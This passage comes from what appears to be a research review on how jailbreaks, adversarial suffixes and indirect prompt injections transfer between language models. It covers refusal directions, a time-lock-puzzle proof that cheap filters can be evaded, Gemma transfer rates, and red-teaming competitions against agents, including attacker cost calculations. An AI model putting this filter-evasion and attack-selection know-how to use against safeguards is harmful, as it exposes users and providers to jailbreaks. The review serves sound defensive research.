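These theories all grew out of work on classifiers, mostly of images. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar explanation for jailbreaks that add a nonsense string to a request. It used a "refusal direction," the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Across 10,000 strings for each of four open models, the strings that pushed the activity most strongly away from refusal were the most likely to transfer. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most about 5% of the variation in whether a string made for one also worked on the other. This resembles the linear picture, with refusal in place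 of the classifier's boundary. But the four models have between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and a single direction may describe refusal less well in a large commercial model with several layers of protection.

### Whether larger models become more alike

If transfer requires similarity, it matters whether models are growing more similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they are. A representation is the list of numbers a network uses internally to describe an input. They hypothesize that as networks get larger and learn more tasks, fewer ways of describing the world serve all those tasks, so networks from different developers settle on similar ones. They compared networks by checking whether inputs that are close neighbors in one are also neighbors in another, and found more agreement among more capable networks. Agreement between language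 and vision models also rose with capability, but only to about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and they leave open whether that is high.

Gupta and colleagues show mathematically that some attacks need not transfer more as models improve. Two networks can give the same answer to every input even if one stores its representations rotated relative to the other. Any change an attacker makes to the input harms both equally. A perturbation applied to the first network's representations, however, points in an effectively random direction in the second, where it does almost nothing. Because a rotation leaves all distances unchanged, Huh and colleagues' measure, which compares neighbors, would score the two networks as identical. Models can therefore converge completely by that measure while attacks on their representations still fail to transfer.

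This distinction matters for models that take both text and pictures. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a picture works more like a change to such a model's internal numbers than like ordinary input, because a separate component translates it into the language model's format. That would explain why two earlier studies could not get picture-based jailbreaks to transfer. Nie and colleagues' altered photographs did transfer to ten commercial systems, but they only had to change what the picture seemed to show. Making a language model break its rules may require a much closer match between models.

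Convergence could also make attacks harder to find while making them transfer better. If models converge on descriptions that people would also recognize, they may lose the faint patterns that many image attacks exploit. Suppose that today half of all attempts succeed on the source model and 20% of those successes transfer, so 10% of attempts work on the target. If better models cut the success rate on the source to 5% and raise the transfer rate to 60%, only 3% of attempts would work on the target. The hypothesis doesn't predict how the success rate on the source will change.

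### Attackers and defenders as players in a game

The theories so far take both models as fixed, but attackers and defenders also choose in response to each other. In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) let the attacker play against a whole class of models, such as every network with a certain design. The attacker cannot see or query the target. It looks for a way of altering inputs that does as much damage as possible to whichever model in the class copes best:

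maximize over attacks [ minimize over models in the class (average error on the attacked inputs) ]

This game provably has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. The attacker's equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain amount of error against every model in the class, including models nobody has trained yet.

This is the strongest theoretical support for premise 1, that attacks built on one model often work on others. But the attacker is guaranteed only the damage the attack does to the most resistant model in the class, which is zero if any model in the class ignores everything the attacker can change. The attacker also has to know what kind of data the target was trained on and which class it belongs to. That is realistic for the small image datasets on which Bose and colleagues tested the method, but much less so for a commercial assistant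 whose developer keeps both secret and adds filters from outside the class.

A defender can also pick at random among several models. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters* that, under mild conditions on the data, this can work better than using any single classifier. If a provider picks between two models by coin toss, and every attack beats exactly one of them, an attacker succeeds half the time. If attacks built for one model also beat the other 60% of the time, the attacker succeeds 80% of the time, so the benefit depends on low transfer.

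Retries also reduce the benefit of randomizing. An attacker with a 50% chance per attempt has a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so randomizing helps most where a single failure exposes the attacker. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, later used a better attack on mixtures of this kind and found them more vulnerable than a single model with ordinary adversarial training. This doesn't contradict Pinot and colleagues' theorem, which establishes that a better mixture exists but not that developers know how to build it.

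#### Whether it pays to conceal a defense

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, quantified a simpler choice. A provider deploys an image classifier with or without a defense, and an attacker chooses which kind to use as a source model. They tested nine attacks across 181 models and found that attackers generally do better when the source is the same kind as the target. The table gives the target's error rate under one of these attacks on a standard collection of everyday photographs.

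| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended source | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended source | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the provider announces a defense, the attacker uses a defended source model and the error rate is 36.41%. If the provider keeps its choice secret, its best strategy is to deploy the undefended model 21.5% of the time. The error rate is then 36.07% whichever source the attacker uses, so secrecy lowers it by 0.34 percentage points. If the provider openly deployed an undefended model, the error rate would be 58.16%, so the defense itself lowers it by almost 22 points, more than sixty times as much as secrecy does.

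The other attacks gave similar results. The provider lost between 0.02 and 1.04 points from disclosure in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and nothing in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the loss was 0.18 points on the photographs and zero on a second dataset of small images. Fenaux and colleagues see this as a sign that transparency and security conflict, since even knowing that a defense exists can help an attacker. Their game does show a conflict, but the losses are too small to justify much secrecy about whether a model has a defense. The game does not show how much the provider would lose by revealing how the defense works.

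Concealment is also less useful to a commercial provider than it is in the game. The attacker in the game sends the target nothing before the final attack, but a real attacker can often send a few test inputs to see whether a defense is present. A provider that followed the optimal strategy would also have to leave some customers with an undefended model, which would be hard to justify to them.

Most evaluations of transfer use only undefended source models, which can understate the danger to defended models by a factor of almost four. In the study's tests on the small images, the best attack from an undefended source raised the defended models' error rate by 4.61 percentage points, while the best attack from a defended source raised it by 17.19. Defended models appear to share weaknesses with each other even when their defenses differ.

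### A filter weaker than the model it guards

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on shared filters, which looked like the cheapest defense in the cost model. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

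The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set but slow to solve. The classic version uses repeated squaring. For example, the setter multiplies the primes 7 and 11 to get 77, then asks for the result of starting with 2 and squaring ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 at each step. A solver works through 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The setter knows the primes, so they can shrink the exponent using (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long, no shortcut is known without the factors. Extra processors do not help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

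In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the solution to such a puzzle decrypts it. The encrypted request and the puzzle both look like random numbers. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random numbers to choose each next word, and the attacker replaces those numbers with the encrypted request and the puzzle, so the resulting text reads like any other innocent prompt. The model in the proof recovers the numbers from the wording, spends the time needed to solve the puzzle, and answers the hidden request. A filter without that much time cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

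Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove related results for other filters. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a filter slower than the model fails, and the proof needs a weaker cryptographic assumption. Filters that check the model's answers can also fail, but only when harm is hard to judge. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. Answers whose danger is plain from the text are easier for an output filter to catch.

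#### The cryptographic assumptions after 2026

The theorem holds only if time-lock puzzles exist. The squaring puzzle depends on factoring being hard, as does RSA, a widely used encryption method. AI systems made several discoveries in cryptography in 2026, and in a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, so RSA could be among them, though some evidence suggests it is not. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the US National Security Agency, in guidance issued on December 2, still suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet upgrade. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, says earlier rumors that AI had broken RSA were false. Scientific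 American reports that an engineer factored RSA-260, a well-known challenge number, but that number has only 260 digits, compared with 925 for a 3,072-bit number.

A large enough quantum computer would break the squaring puzzle, but nobody has built one. Researchers have since made time-lock puzzles from a version of Learning With Errors, the problem of recovering secret numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. This problem is part of lattice cryptography, which uses regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, the company found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the case for them. The panel did not assess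 the version of Learning With Errors that the puzzles use.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, concludes that the mathematical foundations are not crumbling. She co-authored the filter theorem and co-founded a company that sells encryption, so she has an interest in the answer, but the panel's assessment supports the same conclusion. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly refuted the theorem's assumption. Breaking the squaring puzzle would not refute it if a puzzle of another kind remained unbroken.

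#### Whether deployed models fit the theorem

The proof's assumptions about the model are more doubtful than its cryptography. Ball, Gluch and colleagues concede that the model may behave in a contrived way, since it searches innocent-looking prompts for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds. There is no reason to expect an ordinary commercial assistant to do this. An agent that can run code could perform the squarings, but someone would have to tell it how to extract the message, and a filter could detect those instructions. The theorem is more applicable to a model whose training someone has tampered with so that it can already decode the message.

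The theorem also covers only filters that use much less computing time than the model and cannot read its internal activity. Many deployed filters fit this description, because companies want to keep the cost of each query low. A company can avoid the theorem's limits by using a filter that runs with as much computing time as the model or reads the model's internal activity, but either choice makes the defense more expensive or ties it to one model.

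Because the result is an existence proof, it gives no estimate of how many real attacks a low-compute filter would miss. A filter could stop 99% of the attacks people send and still fail against the prompts in the proof. Those prompts would not transfer to other models unless those models had also learned to decode them. The theorem does rule out a low-compute external filter that is guaranteed to work for every possible model. This limit does not apply to permissions, which do not depend on recognizing a harmful prompt.

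## Laboratory measurements of how often attacks transfer

Researchers first measured transfer on image classifiers. In the 2013 work of Szegedy and colleagues, each picture needed its own alteration. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, then found single faint patterns that made a network misclassify most of the ordinary pictures they added them to, and the patterns transferred very well to other networks. Text was harder to attack this way, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount as a color value can. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, got around this by using a computer to search for nonsense strings that, when added to the end of a harmful request, make a model comply. They ran the search on two small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then added the strings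 to 388 harmful requests and sent these to five commercial models. They counted a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to fulfill the request. Success rates differed sharply among the five models, all of which newer models have long since replaced.

| Target model | Success with no string | Best of three short strings | At least one of four strings works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
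| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tried the resulting strings on 13 open models, all now superseded too. They measured how much each string raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer. The average rise was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, even though they tested the strings on the same requests they had used in the search. Strings developed on either the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not work on the other. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. In the journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), they softened "not universal" to "not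 consistently transferable."

Both results can be right, because the two teams counted successful attacks differently. For their highest figures, Zou and colleagues counted an attack on a request as successful if any of four strings worked. For PaLM 2, they also drew eight answers per request and required only one of them to comply. Meade and colleagues averaged over strings and subtracted the harmful answers that a model gave without any string.

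Meade and colleagues also chose harder targets. Six of their 13 models had gone through preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers, and attacks transferred especially poorly to these six. Other models had learned to refuse only by imitating examples of good answers. As a group, these were far easier to attack, but they could look just as safe when not under attack. One that Meade and colleagues trained on answers from Llama2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of harmful requests with no attack added. A low rate of harmful answers to such requests is therefore poor evidence that a model will resist transferred attacks.

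### Predicting which jailbreaks transfer

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for a way to predict which jailbreaks will transfer. They studied 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. From an existing test collection, they took 313 harmful requests and 33 ways of disguising a request, which together make 10,329 adversarial inputs. Each model answered every input ten times, for a total of about two million answers. GPT-4o-mini, given a fixed set of instructions, scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful).

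Angell and colleagues calculated two numbers from each set of ten scores. Jailbreak strength is the average and jailbreak success is the highest. If a model refuses nine times and complies fully once, the strength is 0.1 and the success is 1. They counted an input as successful on a target if its highest score there was at least 0.5. Ten answers give a much more reliable result than one, because the scores for nearly one input in five ranged from 0 to 1, and a test with a single answer could have classed such an input either way.

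To measure how similar two models are, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless requests and recorded each model's internal representation of every request, four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each request, they listed the 100 other requests with the closest representations. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbors on both models' lists divided by the number on either list. For example, if the models share 50 of their 100 neighbors for every request, the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. Huh and colleagues introduced this kind of measure in their work on whether models are converging. Few pairs of the 20 models scored above 0.5.

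Angell and colleagues then calculated how well an input's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target, for all 380 ordered pairs of models. The prediction score is the chance that a randomly chosen input that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and a score of 1 means that every successful input was stronger on the source than every failed one.

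No highly similar pair of models had a low score, which Angell and colleagues describe as the absence of weak transfer. Scores for dissimilar pairs varied widely, and some were high. High similarity therefore looks sufficient but not necessary for good prediction. Similarity and score were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, although only six of the 20 were that large.

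This score measures how well an input's strength on the source predicts its success on the target, not how often attacks transfer. If 500 of 1,000 inputs succeed on the source and only the ten strongest of them succeed on the target, the score is a perfect 1 but the transfer rate is 2%. If instead 60% of inputs succeed on the target regardless of their strength on the source, the transfer rate is 60% but the score is 0.5. So when the score is high, an attacker can use strength on the source to choose which attacks to try first, but very few may work.

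Angell and colleagues also averaged the score over both directions of each pair, so their results don't show whether attacks transfer better from weak models to strong ones or the reverse. Because similarity is the same in both directions too, the 380 ordered pairs provide only 190 distinct data points. Many of the most similar models may also share training data or a common ancestor, so the correlation alone cannot show whether similarity itself helps attacks transfer. The best evidence that it does is that jailbreaks transferred better in all three pairs where the researchers trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests.

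### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal representations

Jailbreaks hidden in pictures have transferred much less well than jailbreaks in text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) developed pictures that jailbroke the models used to develop them. According to Gupta and colleagues, the pictures had little or no effect on other models, even when the researchers developed them on eight varied models at once. Another team independently reached the same result that year.

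Gupta and colleagues ran a series of experiments to test their explanation that a picture acts like a change to such a model's internal numbers. They began with ten image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting point. They counted an attack as a success if the network gave the altered picture the wrong label they had chosen. Changes to the picture worked about as well on new networks as on the networks used to create them, or slightly less well. Changes to the numbers inside a network mostly failed on the others. Changes to the first layer were a partial exception, perhaps because the networks have not yet diverged much there.

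They next attacked language models by feeding in optimized numbers in place of words, which requires the model's weights. The attacks mostly failed on independently developed models but transferred consistently among 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in some additional training. The average cosine similarity between two such versions' representations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. An attack on internal numbers can therefore transfer between models that arrange those numbers in nearly the same way.

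In a further experiment, Gupta and colleagues used 16 models that accept both text and pictures. They developed nonsense strings on two of the models at a time and tried them on the other 14 without any picture. The same string could work on every request on one target and on none on another. Strings tended to work better on targets built around the same language model as the source, while sharing the component that processes pictures made little difference. Attacks on inputs can therefore transfer, but an attacker cannot assume that a given string will work on a given model.

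Gupta and colleagues concluded that picture jailbreaks fail to transfer because of the adapter, the component that translates a picture for the language model. When they bypassed the adapter and optimized its output directly, the attacks did transfer. If they are right, these models are protected by an accident of design, and could lose that protection if many developers adopted the same adapter. But they tested only models with a separate adapter, and the attacks that bypassed it gave erratic results even on the source models.

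### Harmful answers and answers that merely are not refusals

Changing the definition of success can alter a measured transfer rate tenfold. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested four generations of Google's open Gemma models, released between 2024 and 2026. For each generation, he ran an automated search for a varied collection of jailbreaks three times, from different random starting points, and then replayed each collection on the other three generations. A separate 8-billion-parameter language model judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

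In the current version of the study, from November 2026, an attack counts as a success only if the answer is harmful and not a refusal. By that standard, between 12.3% and 33.7% of attacks worked on the generation Mitra had developed them against, and between 1.4% and 7.9% worked when replayed on another generation. The first version counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success, so the replayed attacks appeared to succeed between 14% and 52% of the time. The table shows both measures for three of the generations, along with results for harmful requests that Mitra sent without an attack.

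| Target model | Harmful answers to attacks developed on it | Harmful answers to replayed attacks | Replayed attacks not refused | Harmful answers to plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | 4.7–7.9% | 49–52% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 4.5–6.7% | 44–46% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 1.4–2.8% | 14–18% | 4.6% |

Mitra calculates that counting every non-refusal as a success overstated harmful transfer by a factor of 6 to 16, compared with a factor of only 2 to 3 for attacks on the model generation they came from. A disguised request can apparently get past a model's refusal training without producing anything dangerous. Angell and colleagues also found that weaker judges often marked answers as successful jailbreaks when they contained nothing harmful.

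The replayed attacks look even weaker when compared with plain requests, shown in the last column of the table. Gemma 4 gave harmful answers to 4.6% of plain requests, a higher rate than for any replayed collection, and the same was true of Gemma 3. The comparison is rough because the collections contained a different mix of requests from the plain test, but it suggests that someone who replayed old attacks on these two models would have gained little or nothing over simply asking. Meade and colleagues' method of subtracting the success rate without an attack would have shown this.

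Even the stricter figures are not transfer rates, because Mitra divides by all the attacks he replayed, including those that had failed on the source model. Attacks developed on Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on that model and 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4. The transfer rate was therefore at most 2.4/33.7, or about 7%, which it would reach only if every attack that beat Gemma 4 had also beaten Gemma 3. The bulk attacker in the cost model needed a transfer rate of 22% to break even.

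The judge model is the weakest part of the study. When Mitra had a larger model recheck 46 answers that the judge had labeled harmful, the larger model agreed on 34. The two models almost always agreed about refusals but only weakly about harm, so the stricter measure, harm, is noisier, though it is closer to what people care about. With three searches per generation, Mitra does not claim that the results are statistically significant.

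The Gemma results are also evidence that new versions of a model are not always harder to attack. Gemma 3 was easier to jailbreak than Gemma 2 in every search, and the increase in successful attacks was concentrated in requests about cybercrime and misinformation. Mitra suspects that adding image processing disrupted the model's safety training, but he cannot rule out a change in the training data or method. Gemma 4 also processes images, but it was the hardest of the four models to attack overall. It still gave harmful answers to about half of the attacks that asked for misinformation.

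### A range from 1% to 43%

Two other studies from 2026 show how widely laboratory results can vary. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 jailbreaking methods in their review, *SoK*. They used each method to write prompts against four source models, including Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-v3, and then tried the prompts on three open models with at most 27 billion parameters. They counted an answer as a success if it fulfilled the harmful request. On average, the best method succeeded on the target models 43% of the time, and the worst 4%. Like Mitra, they included every prompt in these rates, whether or not it had worked on the source model.

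The 43% figure is weak evidence of how often attacks transfer to better-defended models. When Xu and colleagues used the same method directly against ten models, it succeeded at least 91% of the time on six of them and at most 5% of the time on the other four (o1-mini, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2.5-Max). The transfer test did not include any of those four as targets. Developers have since released much newer models, so the individual rates are out of date, but the gap shows how much an average depends on which targets it includes.

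The choice of attacks also helps to explain why this result is so much higher than Mitra's. The 43% is the rate for the most successful of 13 methods, while the average across all 13 was about 22%. Mitra's search was designed to collect many different kinds of attack, including ones that did not work well. The higher figure may be more relevant to an attacker who knows which method works best and can use only that one.

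Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, found hardly any transfer between guard models, which are filters that screen pictures and text before they reach the main model. Their attack slightly alters a harmless picture so that the guard flags it as unsafe and blocks an innocent user's request. They tested each altered picture with requests a real user might make, and counted an attack as successful if the guard raised a false alarm. Attacks succeeded between 76% and 86% of the time on the guard used to create them, and between 0.7% and 3.7% on three other guards.

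Nie and colleagues' photographs fooled ten commercial systems with alterations no larger than these, so the size of the alteration cannot explain the difference. Shi and colleagues attribute their result to the guards' different vision encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers. But they also did not want the attack to transfer, since they imagined the attacker as a company trying to disrupt a competitor's service without setting off false alarms in its own. Nie and colleagues, by contrast, developed each photograph on three encoders at once. The low figures therefore measure how much an attack transfers when the attacker is not trying to make it transfer, and a deliberate effort might achieve more.

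### Conditions that raise or lower transfer

Similarity between models generally helps attacks transfer. Zou and colleagues suggest that their strings worked especially well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, and the results from Angell and Gupta and their colleagues also suggest that similarity helps. But a shared brand name doesn't reliably predict transfer. Attacks failed to transfer between two sizes of Llama 2 and rarely transferred between generations of Gemma. These results are compatible with Angell and colleagues' finding, because a well-defended target can resist nearly every attack developed on a similar but weaker model even if the few that succeed are among the strongest.

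Transfer also depends on the relative strength of the source and target models. Ball and colleagues found that nonsense suffixes developed on the better-defended Llama 3.2 worked more often on Qwen 2.5 than suffixes developed on Qwen worked on Llama. Xu and colleagues found that some methods succeeded more often on the target models than on the sources. They think this happens when someone writes prompts against a strong model, fails to beat it, and then tries the same prompts on a weaker one. A strict transfer rate would understate the danger of these methods because it excludes attacks that failed on the source.

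This asymmetry limits how much work an attacker can save by starting from a weak model. An attack that takes a lot of work to develop on a well-defended model may be reusable against many weaker ones. This spreads the work over more targets, but it mainly threatens the companies that have spent least on defense. Fenaux and colleagues found a related pattern in image classifiers, where the best attacks on defended targets came from defended source models.

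The evidence is less clear on whether developing an attack on several models at once improves transfer. When Zou and colleagues added the Guanaco models to their search, a single string's success rate rose from 2.6% to 37.6% on Claude 1 but fell from 34.5% to 29.1% on GPT-4. Gupta and colleagues saw no clear benefit from using up to seven image classifiers instead of one. A longer search can also reduce transfer. In one of Zou and colleagues' runs, transfer rose during the first half of the search and then fell, probably because the string became too specialized to the source models.

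Transfer rates also vary widely between individual requests and strings. In Ball and colleagues' study, some requests were vulnerable to many strings, and some strings worked on many requests. A string sometimes failed on the request it was generated for but worked on others. The average transfer rate between two models therefore may not reveal the few strings that transfer unusually well, which a patient attacker will look for.

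How much an attacker needs from the target matters at least as much as the factors above. It is easiest to make a model misdescribe a picture or answer without refusing, and much harder to get a detailed, harmful answer. Premise 1, that attacks developed on one model often work on others, is well supported for attacks that make models misread images. For jailbreaks, the laboratory evidence supports only a weaker claim, that some attacks transfer to some models, mostly those with weaker defenses.

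### What fixed test sets and small open models leave out

Tests that use a fixed set of attacks underestimate attackers who can adjust them. When Zou and colleagues' attack strings failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, they gave a team member 30 seconds to reword each one, and nearly all of them then worked. Under a strict definition this is no longer transfer, because the researcher adapted each request to the target. But the rewording took little effort, and a test that only replays finished attacks would count all of these cases as failures. Newer models may take far more effort to beat.

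Fixed sets of attacks can also make a model look safer than it is, because once the attacks are public, developers can train their models to refuse them. The measured transfer rate then falls even if an equally good new attack would still work. Xu and colleagues worried that newer models had seen their test requests during training, but concluded from two further experiments that this could not fully explain the newer models' improvement. Meade and colleagues put little weight on their own results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, partly because OpenAI could have blocked the published strings without telling anyone.

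Tests on small open models leave out most of the layers that surround a commercial model. The largest target has 70 billion parameters in Angell and colleagues' study and 31 billion in Mitra's, and neither study placed a filter in front of the model. A commercial product may screen the request, add hidden instructions, screen the answer and suspend users who keep trying. A high transfer rate between two bare models may therefore fall to zero in a product. When an attack fails on a product, an outsider cannot tell which layer stopped it, so the failure is weak evidence of how similar the underlying models are.

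Researchers choose open models because computing gradients and comparing representations requires the weights. Attackers need the weights for the same reason, so an open model is a realistic source for many attacks. It is a less realistic target, because a person who has the weights can usually attack the model directly or train away its refusals. The most useful measurements would come from testing attacks developed on open models against current commercial ones, with enough repeated answers to distinguish transfer from luck. Nie and colleagues did this for pictures, and the public competitions provide such a measurement for agents that read hostile text while they work.

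## Public competitions to attack AI agents

Gray Swan, a security company, offers members of the public prize money to attack commercial models, whereas most of the laboratory tests replayed attacks that a few researchers or an automated search had produced. Each competitor tries to disrupt an agent doing a simulated job. In one, the agent is a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the competitor tries to make it reveal someone else's records. The website hides which company made each model, so competitors cannot single out a brand. It also shows them the agent's response immediately, so they can adjust a failed attack and try again. After the competition, the organizers rerun a selection of the successful attacks on every model to see which transfer.

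The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, helped analyze one of these competitions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that real attackers keep inventing attacks and tailoring them to particular targets, so security tests have to keep changing too.

### The spring 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a four-week competition held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models from eight companies in 44 scenarios. An attempt succeeded if the agent broke a stated policy, for example by selling insulin at ten times the legal maximum price. AI judges made the first decision, and competitors could appeal to human experts. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, or one in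 29, and competitors beat every model repeatedly.

Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time, and indirect prompt injections 27.1%. These rates are higher than one in 29, probably because the researchers divided by user sessions, which can contain several attempts. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. Competitors chose their own methods, so this was not a controlled comparison, but OpenAI's tests of a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar gap. The model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Indirect attacks are also harder to deter, because someone who plants text on a web page doesn't need an account that the AI company could suspend.

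Zou, Lin and colleagues then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. A single attack per scenario made models break their policies in 20% to 60% of scenarios. For most models, including the two new ones, ten attacks were enough in nearly all scenarios. Andy Zou, one of the organizers, said in a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, that 15% to 50% of attacks work on a different model.

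Models from the same company had similar weaknesses. Attacks transferred especially well between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Mitra found much less transfer between generations of Gemma. But he replayed every jailbreak his search had produced, including those that had failed, while Zou, Lin and colleagues reran only attacks that had already worked. If weaknesses pass from one version to the next, customers can't rely on an upgrade to stop old attacks.

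### Which attacks transfer to which models

The second competition, whose results Dziemian and colleagues published in March 2026, was limited to indirect prompt injections. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 succeeded. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios in the final results, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. The number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so there was no sign that competitors were running out of attacks that worked.

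To test transfer, the organizers took up to nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario, 2,679 in total, and ran each attack once on every model that could handle the scenario. The table shows the results for attacks from six of the 13 source models.

| Source model | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (repeat) | 44–81% |
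| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | at least 12% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | above 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks that beat the most robust model worked on other models in about half to four-fifths of attempts, while attacks that beat Qwen, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI likewise describes attacks transferring from more robust models to less robust ones "but not the other way around."

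The 2,679 attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5 (about 67 successes), compared with 53% on Qwen and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 was even less exposed to attacks developed on other companies' models, because at least 22 of the 67 successes were repeats of attacks developed on Opus 4.5 itself, and at least 18 were attacks developed on Sonnet 4.5, which the same company makes. The other 2,485 attacks succeeded at most 27 times, or about 1% of the time.

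### What an attacker saves by reusing attacks

Competitors needed about 200 attempts for each success on Opus 4.5, where the attack success rate was 0.5%, and about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it was 8.5%. The attacks that transfer best therefore also take the most attempts to find.

This limits how much work transfer can save. Someone who wants to attack only Gemini 2.5 Pro has no reason to spend 200 attempts on Opus 4.5 first. The saving is larger for someone who also wants to attack well-defended models. Separate attacks on Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) would take about 200, 100 and 77 attempts. An attack on Opus 4.5 that also worked on the other two would save about 177 attempts. If it instead worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 (4.8%), it would save only about 33, because those models are easy to attack directly.

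Finding attacks on a weaker model and reusing them on a stronger one takes more attempts than attacking the stronger model directly. A successful attack on Sonnet 4.5 takes about 100 attempts to find, and at a transfer rate of 12%, an attacker would need about eight such attacks to beat Opus 4.5 once. That comes to roughly 830 attempts, compared with 200 for attacking Opus 4.5 directly. The direct route would take fewer attempts even if the transfer rate were twice as high.

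Transfer matters more if the attacker can practice freely but gets only one try at the real target, perhaps because a failed attack would alert somebody. An attack that has already beaten Sonnet 4.5 has at least a 12% chance of beating Opus 4.5 on the first try, compared with 0.5% for an untested one. But an attacker who knows that the target runs on Opus 4.5 can usually buy access to that model and practice on it directly, and attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on it again at least half the time. Transfer between different companies' models matters most when the attacker doesn't know which model the target uses or can't get access to it.

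These results favor the company with the best-defended model over both attackers and competitors. Attacks developed against other models rarely work on its model, so its spending on defense is not wasted when a rival releases a weaker one. Its competitors lack this protection, because some attacks developed against the strongest model also work on theirs.

Attackers keep a clear advantage over poorly defended models. An attacker who doesn't care which systems they break into can ignore Opus 4.5 and develop attacks on Qwen. Those attacks worked 25% to 64% of the time on the weaker models, while the bulk attacker in the cost model needed a success rate of only 22%.

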